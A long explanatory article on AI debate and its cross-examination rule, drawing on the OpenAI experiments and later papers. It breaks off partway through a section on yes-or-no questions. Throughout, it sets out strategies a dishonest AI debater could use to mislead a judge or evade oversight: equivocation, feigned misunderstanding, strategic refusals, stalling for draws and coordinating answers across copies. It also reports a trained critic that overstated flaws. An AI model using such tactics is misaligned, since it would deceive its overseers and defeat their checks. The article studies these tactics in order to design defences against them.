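# Can evasive or copycat debaters defeat cross-examination in AI debate?

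## What is cross-examination in AI debate, and why was it added?

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for the supervisor to check alone. Two AI systems argue over an answer in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and the judge picks a winner. The honest debater defends the correct answer truthfully, while the dishonest debater defends a worse answer by any means the rules allow. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI added a rule called cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate and show the judge the reply. The copy has no access to anything said after that point, so it cannot tailor its reply to later arguments.

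Cross-examination was added to catch a debater that means one thing early on and something else later. Whether it works depends on whether a dishonest debater can evade it, perhaps by never saying anything definite enough to contradict, or by copying whatever its questioner does.

### Debate as first proposed

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate to address a limit of ordinary training from human feedback: people can reward good behaviour only if they can recognise it. OpenAI's announcement of the work, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), gives the example of an agent that coordinates a large set of industrial robots, whose behaviour may be too complicated for anyone to follow. A second system that looks for faults might help, because someone who could never have worked out an answer may still be able to tell which of two experts has the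 better case, roughly as a jury does with expert witnesses.

In the simplest version, two debaters each answer a question, and their answers may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. One debater's win is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues meant to train the debaters by self-play, in which a model debates itself and the judge's verdict is its reward, much as the strongest Go programs learned by playing themselves. A second model can learn to predict the verdicts, so that people don't have to read every debate. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

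"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows this single line through an enormous tree of possible arguments, without listing the beaches, the weather by month or the other candidate islands. The hope is that when two strong players choose the line, the judge can learn about the whole tree from its outcome. This works only if the players stand by what they have said. If Alice answers the Bali suggestion with "no, wait, Hawaii", she should lose, since Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska.

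In the 2018 paper's only machine experiment, the liar did considerably better when it did not have to commit to an answer at the start. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from six visible pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time when those pixels were chosen at random. In the debates, two players who could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other trying to mislead the judge. The honest player won 88.9% of games when the liar had to name its false digit at the start, but 74.4% when any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, which let the liar settle on a digit during the game. The players had no language and could not lie about a pixel, so the results are only weak evidence of how arguments in words would go.

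Irving and colleagues rested their whole proposal on the claim that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and said that only experiments could show whether this holds in a given setting. Debate rewards the winner, so if well-made lies win often enough, self-play will train debaters to lie well. Beth Barnes, who worked on the later OpenAI experiments, told the interviewer Daniel Filan in 2021 that a debater's win is evidence for its answer only if the opponent was playing well and would have raised any good criticism. For debate to work, honest play must therefore generally beat the best dishonest play.

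### Narrowing the dispute

The honest side relies mainly on recursion, which means narrowing a debate to one disputed sub-claim, then to a part of that, until the judge can check what is left. Irving and colleagues explained it with prime numbers. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are up to some huge number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of that range. If her total is false, her count for at least one of the halves must be false, and Bob names that half. Alice then has to split it the same way, and Bob names a quarter. They continue until they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether that number is prime.

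About 100 halvings are enough to reach any one of the more than 10³⁰ numbers with up to 100 binary digits. The judge only has to add and subtract along the way and test one number for primality at the end. Bob doesn't need to be eloquent as long as he knows where the lie is and Alice sticks to the figures she has given.

### The OpenAI experiments of 2019

Language models in 2018 were not good enough to argue like this in words, so people played the debaters next. A team at OpenAI spent the second half of 2019 on this, and *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the work. They framed the problem as one about experts and laypeople. If you pay a physicist according to how good the answers look to someone who knows no physics, you can expect lazy and wrong answers. Rules that make a human expert honest in front of a layperson might also help train a machine. If nobody can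 find such rules for people, the prospects for systems with superhuman expertise look worse.

The team took its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need careful thought and little mathematics. For example, if an ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water and then melts, does the water level fall, stay the same or rise? The team had also tried reading-comprehension questions in which the judge saw only quotations from a text. It chose physics partly because the answers depend on concepts that confuse the judge, a problem debate will eventually have to handle. The team dropped a question about the odd behaviour of slinkies because videos showed clearly what happens but nobody on the team could find a convincing explanation of why, which left the debaters with no reasoning to examine.

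At first the debaters alternated free-text statements of up to 350 characters. The team planned to show the transcripts to many workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and compare their accuracy with how accurate judges were before reading anything and after reading one explanation. The workers rushed, so the team brought in better judges who could talk with the debaters. The debates still did not work reliably, even when smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

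Barnes and colleagues then stopped looking for a statistical edge over a baseline. They wanted honest play to have a "fundamental, systematic advantage", so they aimed for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most 10 minutes to read the debate and decide. Setting the target this high also let the team see much sooner whether a set of rules was close to meeting it.

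Free-text debate failed mainly because the dishonest debater could evade questions and keep attention off the weak part of its case. Barnes told Filan that she thought the problem was more basic than inattentive judges. A layperson listening to two physicists who each say the other has made a mistake can't tell which accusation to follow up, even by listening closely. The debaters do know, so the rules have to make use of their knowledge. The team also worried about who gets to frame the question. A dishonest debater could break the problem down in a misleading way using claims that were each true, and an honest debater who could only attack that account tended to do badly.

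The team responded with a structured debate in which both sides write at the same time and both must build a case. In each round, a debater supports its position with two to four claims, and the whole argument must fit into 250 characters. Each debater then gets another 250 characters to object to the other's argument. The other debater either concedes or challenges each objection, and one of the challenged objections becomes the subject of the next round. The team had no settled method for choosing which one, so it let the dishonest debater choose, because the rules should work even in the harder case. The rounds stop at a fixed depth, or earlier if no challenged objection remains. The judge then decides the last round, which determines the outcome of the whole debate.

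Barnes and colleagues illustrated the format with a small version of the prime-counting game. The dishonest debater claims that there are 9 primes up to 20, and the honest debater says there are 8. In the next round, they disagree about the numbers up to 10, where the dishonest debater counts 5 primes and the honest one counts 4. They then disagree about whether there are two primes "between 5 and 10" or only one. A judge could easily check this if "between" were clear, but 5 is itself prime, so the answer is two if the interval includes 5 and one if it doesn't. A debater who counts 5 in both the lower and upper intervals gains an extra prime, even though each half of the count looks correct on its own.

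Recursion revealed a new problem with ambiguity. To give the judge something small enough to check, the debaters must take part of an argument out of context, and a phrase without its context can often have more than one meaning. A limit of 250 characters leaves little room for definitions, especially when the concepts are new to the judge. The dishonest debater could wait to see which part of its argument was attacked and then claim to have meant whatever best defended that part. The judge could not rule that ambiguity loses, because the honest debater has the same 250 characters and will be ambiguous too.

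### The rule and the judge's instructions

Barnes told Filan that her first idea was to have the debaters commit in advance by writing down every claim they would want to use and then drawing only on that list. This was hopeless because no one can list everything they might need to say to an opponent who is free to attack anywhere. Paul Christiano mentioned the difficulty to Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, and she suggested questioning a copy of the debater that lacks what the debater learned later in the debate. The debater then never has to write the list. Its opponent can ask for any entry when needed, and the copy has to answer as if the rest of the debate had not happened.

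In the 2019 rules, a debater may cross-examine instead of making an argument. It picks an earlier claim, objection or cross-examination answer and writes a question of at most 200 characters. The question goes to a snapshot copy, which is a copy of the debater who wrote that text, as it was just after writing it. The copy answers in at most 200 characters. The questioner may ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show, so if the answers vary, it can pick one that conflicts with what the opponent says now. The questioning takes place outside the main debate, and the judge reads only the question and answer that the questioner puts into the transcript, with a note of who gave the answer.

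People cannot copy themselves, so the human debaters had to approximate cross-examination. In one version, a debater who gets an unexpected answer to a question about an earlier round sends the debate back to that round. The opponent confirms its answer there, and the two replay the debate from that point. A losing player could keep calling for replays forever, so this version relies on good faith. The researchers accepted that because they were using people to work out a game meant for machines, for which saving a copy is easy.

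The judge is also told to assume that at least one of the two debaters never lies or misleads. A debater caught in a lie therefore loses outright, and the judge can accept any claim on which both debaters agree. This helps the judge because spotting a lie is often much easier than weighing two long cases against each other. The assumption also explains why a single contradictory answer from a copy can be so damaging.

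The assumption that one debater is honest may be false, and two dishonest debaters could agree on a falsehood. Barnes and colleagues replied that the verdict in such a debate does not affect which strategy is best, because honesty is still the best strategy if it beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time. This argument concerns where training should end up, and they were less sure how it would get there. Early in training, both debaters may well be dishonest, and a judge who reliably favours only complete honesty gives them little reason to become slightly more honest.

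In 2019, Barnes and colleagues said that cross-examination seemed promising in several practical examples, which is much weaker evidence than a measured success rate. They were still revising the rules a year later. *Debate update*, a December 2020 follow-up by Barnes and Christiano, paired the problems they had met with remedies. Cross-examination was the remedy for ambiguity, and the structured format was the remedy for evasiveness. They also added a small penalty for choosing where to recurse, to stop a debater from asking the same question forever. They had no remedy for obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that an argument is flawed but neither can feasibly find the flaw.

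Later papers kept cross-examination but changed those rules. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a version in which a debater may at any point erase its opponent's memory of the current debate and ask it to commit to whether a proposition is true or false. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) treat debate with cross-examination as an established protocol, but they study a mathematical version from 2024. In that version, the debaters query independent copies of each other, and the judge steps in only when a debater disputes a step.

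## How does questioning a copy catch a debater who changes its meaning?

A debater can defend a false argument against any single attack if one of its claims has two meanings. Barnes and colleagues described a dishonest debater who argues that X is true and that X implies Y, so Y must be true. X has a weak reading, which is true but does not imply Y, and a strong reading, which implies Y but is false. The debate will follow only one of the two steps, so the dishonest debater can wait to see which one the honest debater challenges before choosing a reading. The dishonest debater then claims to have meant the weak reading if the challenge is to X, or the strong reading if the challenge is to the step from X to Y.

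Barnes and colleagues compared this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and, when challenged, says they only meant a modest one.

If X had only two readings, the honest debater could ask which one its opponent meant before choosing a step to attack. Asking doesn't solve the problem when the debaters can't make X precise within the amount of text the judge can read, because at least two readings always remain and the dishonest debater can still pick between them.

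The honest debater could also wait for its opponent to settle on a reading, then explain to the judge that the other half of the argument fails under that reading. Barnes and colleagues found that this did not seem to work reliably. The explanation takes up space, and the judge has to consider a step the debate has already moved past.

### Asking before the debater knows where the attack will come

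Cross-examination fixes the meaning of a statement at the time the debater makes it. Barnes told Filan that a statement means whatever its author would have said it meant if asked right after writing it. The opponent can ask that question later by questioning a copy of the debater saved at that point.

The copy has seen none of the later rounds, so it has to choose a reading of X without knowing which one will be convenient. If it always gives the weak reading, the honest debater accepts X and attacks the step from X to Y. If it always gives the strong reading, the honest debater attacks X itself. If its reading varies, the honest debater can show the judge two conflicting answers. The dishonest debater's argument depended on choosing the reading after seeing the attack, and it can no longer do that.

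In the prime-counting debate, the dishonest debater counts five primes up to 10 by adding two primes "between 5 and 10" to the three up to 5. If "between 5 and 10" includes 5, the total counts 5 twice, and if it doesn't, that range contains only one prime.

The honest debater asks a copy to restate "between 5 and 10" using only the signs <, > and =. The copy answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. The honest debater now knows to object to the second count, and the final round is about whether that range contains two primes or one. The judge can read the copy's definition and check the five numbers it covers. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have accepted the count and challenged the addition instead.

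The honest debater asks its question before objecting, so it can use the answer to plan its attack and as evidence. Barnes and colleagues added that answers from copies can also establish claims that neither side disputes.

Commitment mattered even more in a harder version of the digit-guessing experiment by Irving and colleagues, where the judge saw only four pixels. The honest player won 59.7% of games when the liar could change its story and 85.2% when it could not. When the honest player moved first, commitment raised its win rate from 51.0% to 83.8%. The liar did badly under commitment even though it could use whichever of the nine false digits worked best. But that experiment forced the liar to commit fully to one simple claim, whereas cross-examination commits a debater only on the points its opponent asks about.

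### The iceberg with an air bubble

Barnes and her colleagues first ran into this kind of equivocation in the iceberg debates. An iceberg containing a large air bubble floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. The debater had left it unclear whether "the iceberg" included the air.

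Suppose the ice weighs 900 grams and the air in the bubble weighs almost nothing. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, so the ice and bubble together displace about 900 millilitres, of which, say, 800 is ice and 100 is bubble. When the air escapes and water fills the hole, the ice sinks until it displaces 900 millilitres by itself. The displacement of the ice has risen by 100 millilitres, but the combined displacement of ice and air is the same as before, so the water level does not change.

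"The iceberg's displacement increases" is therefore true if "displacement" means the volume of ice only, but it doesn't follow that the water spills over. If it means the volume of ice and air below the waterline, an increase would make the water rise, but that volume doesn't increase. The honest debater asks a copy of its opponent which of the two it means.

If the copy usually answers that it means only the ice, the honest debater accepts that this displacement increases and attacks the conclusion instead. The water can spill over only if the total displacement increases, and in the example the ice has merely moved into 100 millilitres of space that the bubble used to occupy.

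If the copy usually answers that "the iceberg" means the ice and the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more. The air escapes instead of sinking lower in the water. The ice and air together displaced 900 millilitres before the air escaped, and the ice alone displaces 900 millilitres afterwards.

Barnes and colleagues expected the honest debater to win reliably in both cases, though they did not report a win rate. The copy might also evade the question by refusing to answer or rejecting both options, which needs separate treatment.

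One question may not be enough, because "the displacement due to the iceberg" has more than two reasonable meanings. It could be the volume of ice below the waterline or the displacement caused by the iceberg's weight. "Weight" could mean mass times gravity, or the downward force the iceberg exerts, which is slightly smaller because air buoys it up. The displacement could even include air as well as water. Barnes and colleagues worked through only ambiguities that a single question can settle. For ambiguities that need more questions, they offered what they called a "hand-wavy" argument that a debater who can expect questions about anything it has said must in effect construct its whole argument at the start. That seems plausible for a short argument about ice, but it's less clear how an opponent would ask about every ambiguous phrase in a long argument on a subject the judge has never studied.

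### Asking the same question ten times

Suppose a debater asks a copy the same question ten times, as the 2019 rules allow. Each time, the copy independently gives one answer with probability *p* and the other with probability 1 − *p*. All ten replies are the first answer with probability *p*¹⁰ and the second with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰, so the debater gets each answer at least once with probability 1 − *p*¹⁰ − (1 − *p*)¹⁰.

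| How often the copy gives its usual answer | Chance that ten questions yield both answers | Questions needed for a 99% chance of both |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.8% | 8 |
| 90% | 65% | 44 |
| 99% | 10% | 459 |

A debater that answers at random will almost certainly contradict itself. One that gives the same answer 99% of the time usually won't, but the honest debater can use that answer to work out which step to attack. Suppose the copies nearly always answer "ice only", so the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If the dishonest debater then claims it had meant ice and air, the honest debater can contradict it with a single copy's reply of "ice only", which it will almost certainly have.

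Mixing the answers doesn't solve the dishonest debater's problem. When there are two possible answers, a copy must give one of them at least half the time. The chance that this answer appears in ten tries is at least 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 99.9%. If the honest debater attacks the step that this answer makes false, the chance of having no quotation to contradict a switch in readings is at most about one in a thousand. This calculation assumes the replies are independent, which may not hold for copies of a language model.

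The same rule can hurt an honest debater that makes occasional mistakes. If its copies misread a question 1% of the time, asking ten times has about a 10% chance of producing at least one wrong answer. The dishonest debater can show the judge that answer and leave out the nine good ones. If it asks ten times about each of ten statements, the chance of getting at least one wrong answer rises to 63%. The judge's instructions make this worse, because a debater caught in a lie loses outright and a mistake may look just like a lie.

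The dishonest debater can also choose what to ask. One reader commenting on Barnes and colleagues' post worried about questions so obscure that two honest players might well answer them differently, like the puzzle about a tree falling in a forest. Another reader asked about a correct argument that uses the same symbol for 4 in one place and for 2 in another. The honest debater seems safer in this second case, because each copy answers about a particular statement and knows its context, so different answers about different statements need not conflict.

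Allowing fewer questions would help the honest side more than it would hurt it. With five questions, a copy that answers at random would still give both answers 94% of the time, while an honest copy with a 1% error rate would make a mistake only 5% of the time. Alternatively, the judge could see every reply and so distinguish a single mismatch in ten, which looks like a mistake, from an even split, which looks like equivocation. But ten replies of 200 characters each total 2,000 characters, eight times the space a debater gets for an entire argument, and the rules were meant to spare the judge from reading that much.

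### What the argument depends on

Everything above assumes that the copy does not know what happened later in the debate. Even if the later rounds are deleted from its memory, the wording of a question can still reveal which step is under attack. For example, the copy could work this out from a question that says the water can't spill over unless the total displacement goes up. A safer question is "Do you mean only the ice, or the ice and the air?", which would make sense whichever step was under attack. The questioner has reason to avoid hints because it wants an answer that the copy could not have tailored to the attack.

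Barnes and colleagues designed a way to check whether a human debater's answer depended on later events in the debate. The debaters play in teams of two, and one member of each team leaves the room before the debate starts. If a debater suspects that its opponent has adjusted an answer, the opponent's partner reads the debate only up to the statement in question and answers the same question. The challenger's partner then reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which answer came from the person who had seen less. If the guess is correct, the challenger's team wins the debate. The researchers had not tested this method, and a reader pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time, so any team with a less than even chance of winning should issue a challenge whether or not it suspects anything.

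The honest debater must also be able to predict its opponent's answers. It can ask what one phrase means, but it cannot ask about every phrase in a large argument, so it has to know which questions are worth asking and where the answers will lead. Barnes and colleagues assumed that it would know, because the two debaters are copies of the same model. One reader objected that copies need not know everything about each other. Two copies racing to solve different puzzles would each focus on their own and learn little about the other's, even if both copies could see both puzzles. The reply was that the debaters should share their internal computations as well as their trained weights, which would make them more like one model consulted twice than two models working separately. Barnes made the same assumption when she explained the idea to Filan.

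Being predictable hurts the dishonest debater, so it has an incentive to give answers that surprise its opponent but match those of its own copies. Barnes and colleagues compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies of one another. Teammates lose if they choose different moves, but they cannot agree on a move without the other team knowing it too. The researchers suspected that cross-examination, treated as a formal game, has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side would want to change. If so, training might keep shifting between strategies instead of settling on honesty.

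Even a perfect prediction of what the opponent means is useful only if the honest debater can tell which step that meaning makes false. The debater can do this in the iceberg example with its knowledge of physics, but in an obfuscated argument it couldn't tell which step to attack even if every term were clearly defined.

Finally, the judge has to notice the contradiction and understand why it matters. This is easy when one answer leaves out the number 5 and the debater's argument needs to include it, but harder when the judge has to see that the displacement of the ice and the displacement of the ice with its air bubble are different quantities.

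Recent evidence suggests that the way debaters present a case can sway people even when the facts stay the same. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had language models write 68 debates about short detective stories. One side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, a model rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known weakness in human judgement, using anchoring on early information, logical fallacies, jargon or length. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate. The rewriting moved verdicts towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), and it could help either the true or the false accusation.

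None of the four techniques had a statistically significant effect by itself. The estimate for logical fallacies was 7.1 points, with an interval from −3.9 to 18.0. Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six language models acting as judges, so ordinary rhetoric might have less effect. Their list of seven fallacies did not include equivocation, and their debaters could not question copies of each other. The participants never got to compare two short, conflicting answers, which may be much easier to judge than six speeches about a crime.

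## Can a debater escape by refusing to give a definite answer?

If a copy refuses to choose between two readings of a claim, the honest debater can't plan its argument around an answer or point out a contradiction. A dishonest debater that expects questioning might therefore learn to commit to as little as possible. The people who played the dishonest side in OpenAI's 2019 debates did this before the team added cross-examination.

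### How the human debaters avoided questions

In their early free-text debates, Barnes and colleagues saw dishonest debaters ignore questions and requests to focus on one part of the argument. Some pretended to misunderstand a question or claimed it was too badly specified to answer. Often the debaters just repeated the most compelling part of their case in slightly different words. The judge struggled to track which questions had been answered, so debaters could ignore one with little consequence.

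In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same after the ice melted if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied from place to place. The dishonest debater asked what "the density varying" meant and whether the overall density stayed constant. It then asked why the honest debater gave the same answer for two cases with different densities. Barnes and colleagues say the dishonest debater was pretending not to understand in order to stall and take control of the debate.

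The debater didn't need to ask for clarification, though the request sounds careful. Floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into that same weight of water, however its density varies. A debater that was honestly unsure what the question meant could have said that the water level stays the same on both readings.

One reader of the 2019 work expected a debater trapped on some point to start arguing that the point is irrelevant. Research on political interviews helps explain this kind of evasion. *AsymVerify at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), which describes a system for detecting evasive answers, cites a 1990 theory by Bavelas and colleagues that people equivocate when every direct answer would hurt them. Cross-examination is meant to put a dishonest debater in this position.

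Cross-examination can at least remove the excuse that a question is unclear. One of the OpenAI researchers explained in a reply to a reader that a snapshot copy settles the meaning of a question just as it does for a statement. A debater that doesn't understand "the density varying" can ask a copy of the questioner outside the main debate and then answer, rather than use a turn to ask for clarification in front of the judge.

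### Losing the use of a claim

Barnes and colleagues argued that a debater can't stay vague forever, because it needs specific claims to support its answer. Suppose the dishonest debater's case depends on a claim C. The honest debater asks a copy of the dishonest debater whether C is true, and the copy replies that the claim is "framed in the wrong way" and is neither true nor false. If the dishonest debater later relies on C, the honest debater can show the judge this reply. The researchers thought this should prevent the dishonest debater from using C, but their rules include no automatic penalty, so it is up to the judge to disregard the claim.

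In the iceberg debate, the water can spill over only if the ice and air together displace more water after the air escapes (claim C). If a copy affirms C, the honest debater can attack C because it is false. If the copy denies C, there is no reason for the water to spill. If the copy refuses to answer, the dishonest debater can't use C and is no better off than if the copy had denied it.

This works less well if the dishonest debater never states C. It can say that the ice sinks lower and takes up more room underwater, so the water spills over. When the honest debater presents the refusal, the dishonest debater can reply that it never relied on C. The honest debater then has to show that the argument fails without C. It could ask a copy whether the water could spill over if the ice and air together displaced no more than before. The copy would concede that the argument needs C if it answered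 no, and if it answered yes, it would be making a false claim about a single physical fact, which is easier to check than the whole argument. But the copy can refuse to answer this question too.

Barnes and Christiano later gave the honest debater a way to attack a misleading implication even if its opponent won't state it. Each round includes an extra question about which answer is better, given everything the debaters have said in that round. If the claims are all true but don't support the conclusion, the honest debater can make this question the subject of the next round and explain why they don't. The judge then has to follow an argument about how several claims fit together, which is the kind of explanation that did not work reliably in the earlier iceberg debates.

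A debater could also refuse to affirm C and then bring in a different claim at the end, when there is little time left to question it. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026) points to American policy debate, a competitive format that bars new arguments in closing speeches. A commenter there proposed that each AI debater set out its whole case at the start and later add only direct replies to new developments. In 2020, a reader made a similar suggestion to Barnes and Christiano, and the reply was that it would work only for arguments short enough to write out in full. Debate is supposed to handle much longer arguments.

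### What a refusal costs the judge

Unanswered questions add nothing to the judge's work if they stay outside the main debate, but a refusal takes up space there if the honest debater quotes it. One question and answer can take up to 400 characters, more than a debater gets for a whole argument. The quoted exchange also replaces an argument, so the honest debater may have to give up a turn to show that its opponent gave no definite answer.

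Barnes and colleagues hoped that the honest debater could rephrase its question to meet the copy's objections, then quote a reply that showed its opponent being unhelpful. This seems fair, since a single refusal might be due to a bad question. But to show that the opponent refused to answer even after a reasonable rephrasing, the honest debater may need to quote both exchanges, which could take 800 characters.

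The judge can trust that the copy gave the quoted reply, but still has to decide whether the reply was reasonable. That is easy to decide if the question asks for a single fact. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026), which uses a model to detect evasive answers as part of a training penalty, gives the example of a question about the year a particular English chemist died. The answer identifies him as William Crookes and adds that he was active in the mid-19th century, but never gives the year he died.

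A refusal that comes with a reason can be harder to recognise. *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) tested a classifier on politicians' answers and found 12 clear non-replies that the classifier had labelled as ambivalent. In one, from 1992, the speaker refused to answer because the questioner seemed interested in "assigning blame". The classifier may have treated the reason as a partial answer, and a judge could make the same mistake when a copy explains why a question about displacement is misguided.

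Another of the 12 is from 1953, when someone told the president that one question was still unanswered and he replied, "What's that?" The dataset counts this as a non-reply, though he probably needed to know what the question was before he could answer it. A judge who punished every such answer would also punish honest requests for clarification.

The judge may also believe an accusation of evasion without checking it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studied debates about code and logic problems in which one model proposed an answer and another criticised it. In two debater-judge pairings, debate did not help, and the judge verified claims much less often once the critic joined in. It treated the critic's disagreement as testimony instead of checking it. If judges treated accusations of evasion this way, debaters would have a reason to make them even when they were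 false.

Training seems able to produce that behaviour. In the experiments in Brown-Cohen and Kenton's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, one model wrote solutions to maths problems and another learned to criticise them in front of a judge model. The critic pointed out real mistakes, but it also wrote in capital letters and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. The debaters could not cross-examine each other, so the experiments do not show how a judge would treat a quoted refusal to answer.

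### When an honest debater can't say yes or no

The most serious problem with punishing refusals is that refusing is sometimes the right response. A reader of the 2019 work gave the example "Are viruses alive?" An honest debater might say that viruses carry genes and evolve but can't reproduce without a host, and that "alive" is too vague for a yes or no. This answer takes the same form as a dishonest debater's claim that a question about displacement is badly framed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a version of cross-examination that asks the debater to commit to true or false, which would not allow the honest answer.

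The judge could call such a debate a tie, but the reader worried that this might produce many ties from which the judge learns very little. A tie is even less useful when someone has to choose between two actions. Someone asking whether it would be right to do A or B may decide that "right" is too vague to settle the matter and still have to do one of them.

An honest debater can often avoid a flat refusal by answering separately for each meaning of an ambiguous phrase. It could say that viruses are not alive if life requires reproducing without a host, but are alive if evolving by natural selection is enough. This commits it to a definite answer under both meanings. A dishonest debater in the iceberg case can't safely do the same. If it says that the displacement of the ice increases but the displacement of the ice and air together doesn't, it has conceded the debate. When a copy objects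 to a yes-or-no question, the honest debater should therefore ask for an answer under each meaning. This becomes impractical when a phrase has too many meanings to list in 200 characters.

Language models do not usually state their assumptions or mention missing context before answering unless asked. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested models on questions that lacked the information needed to identify their subject. When the models tried to answer, they were wrong 52.0% of the time. Only 27 of their 471 attempted answers first stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context. Otherwise, the models asked for clarification or answered as if nothing were missing. Penalising every refusal could lead models to guess instead of asking for clarification.

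Barnes and Christiano proposed having the judge decide which of two answers is better instead of whether a claim is true. Their example was "The King of France is bald", which is hard to call true or false because France has no king. The honest debater could say so, and the judge could prefer that answer to a simple yes or no. Similarly, an explanation of why viruses are a borderline case could beat a bare "yes". A vague remark about displacement should still lose to a specific and correct answer. The judge then needs no separate rule against refusing, but must be able to tell a useful explanation from one that only sounds thoughtful.

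They also found that some of their physics questions were ambiguous from the start. They brought in a "question-definer" to keep debaters from arguing over definitions. This person explains what the original question means without seeing the debate or the correct answer, and should know about as much physics as the judge.

Debaters who are uncertain about a well-defined claim can give a probability instead of a definite answer. Barnes and Christiano proposed scoring these probabilities so that a debater does best by reporting its real confidence. Suppose a debater thinks a claim has a 5% chance of being true, and its penalty is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct outcome. It expects an average penalty of 0.29 if it honestly reports 5%, 1 if it hedges by reporting 50%, and 4.1 if it lies by reporting 95%.

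In the mathematical version studied by Holland and colleagues, the debater defending the answer must give a probability in every round, so it can't refuse. Requiring a probability doesn't help with the question about viruses, which is hard for reasons other than uncertainty about the facts.

### Playing for a draw

A dishonest debater with a losing case may not need to win the argument if it can confuse the judge enough to produce a draw. Barnes and colleagues worried about this and thought cross-examination might create new ways to do it. Suppose the honest debater wins 90% of debates that reach a clear result. If its opponent can stall a quarter of all debates, and the judge guesses the winner of those, the honest debater's overall win rate falls to 80%. If the opponent can stall every debate, the rate falls to 50%, and training on the verdicts no longer favours honesty.

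The 2019 rules limit the number of rounds, so evasion can't keep a debate going forever, but the judge may not have learned much by the end. Barnes and Christiano added a small penalty for choosing where to recurse. This discourages some stalling, but a debater can still give empty answers without penalty. After each round, each debater decides whether to accept the penalty. If neither does, the debate ends, and if both do, one is picked at random to choose where the debate goes next.

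Confusing arguments can also leave the honest debater without a definite answer. In one of the 2019 debates, Barnes played both sides of a question about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. She was confident that, without friction, the water from both must travel equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't find the mistake. If the dishonest debater had asked her honest side which step was wrong, the truthful answer would have been "I don't know". If the judge punished all non-answers, the dishonest side would then have won a debate that might otherwise have been a draw.

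### Penalising contradictions

In an online discussion of Google DeepMind's safety work, a critic of debate imagined an inventor trying to convince your boss that a box can produce electricity forever. A defender of debate replied that cross-examination could show that the inventor agrees, in other contexts, that perpetual motion is impossible. The critic objected that both debaters are the same AI in different contexts, so the same would be true of both. The defender answered that an honest strategy gives the same answer in every context. If inconsistency carries a penalty, honest debaters have an advantage, and training should favour honesty.

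The critic was not convinced. Debaters would now have two goals, winning the argument and never changing their position on any part of it, and the critic thought the second was poorly defined. The critic asked how much each contradiction should count, and what would happen if several claims all depended on one other claim. Debaters might also learn to agree on every supporting claim and disagree only about whether those claims imply the answer. The defender referred the critic to earlier work on debate instead of answering each point.

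How to weigh contradictions matters less under the 2019 rules, which leave it to the judge instead of scoring consistency separately. If the debaters agree on everything except the final inference, the extra question about which answer is better lets them argue about that inference. But a copy that never answers can't contradict itself, so penalizing only inconsistency would encourage debaters to refuse to answer.

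Barnes and colleagues acknowledged that some dishonest strategy might defeat cross-examination, probably by combining evasion with inconsistency. Suppose a copy refuses to say what "the iceberg" means 90% of the time, answers "ice only" 5% of the time, and answers "ice and air" the other 5%. If the honest debater asks ten times, it has a 15% chance of getting both definite answers, a 50% chance of getting just one of them, and a 35% chance of getting only refusals. A copy that answered at random without ever refusing would almost always give both answers in ten tries.

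Refusing to give a definite answer works only if the judge is lenient about refusals, because the honest debater can almost always show the judge one. The judge has some reason to be lenient, since a refusal isn't a lie and an honest debater may also have to refuse. The judge could treat ten refusals more harshly than one, but under the 2019 rules it sees only the one reply that the honest debater chooses to show.

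Barnes and Christiano left this question open in their December 2020 update and still relied on the structured format to prevent evasion. In describing cross-examination, they considered only debaters that commit to their answers and debaters that contradict themselves. They did not explain what the judge should do when a copy of a debater usually refuses to answer but occasionally does.

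## Do yes-or-no questions force a commitment?

A debater has less room to be vague in a yes-or-no answer than in a 200-character one, and two yes-or-no answers are easy to compare. One reader of the 2019 work suggested using yes-or-no questions to repair the version of cross-examination that Barnes and colleagues designed for two-person teams but never tested. In the discussion, readers found ways for a dishonest team to give matching answers without committing to anything, and ways to make an honest team's answers differ.

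### How the test with partners works

Suppose A challenges B's answer about what a phrase from round 2 meant. B's partner, who has read only as far as round 2, answers the same question. A's team wins if A's partner can tell which answer came from B's partner.

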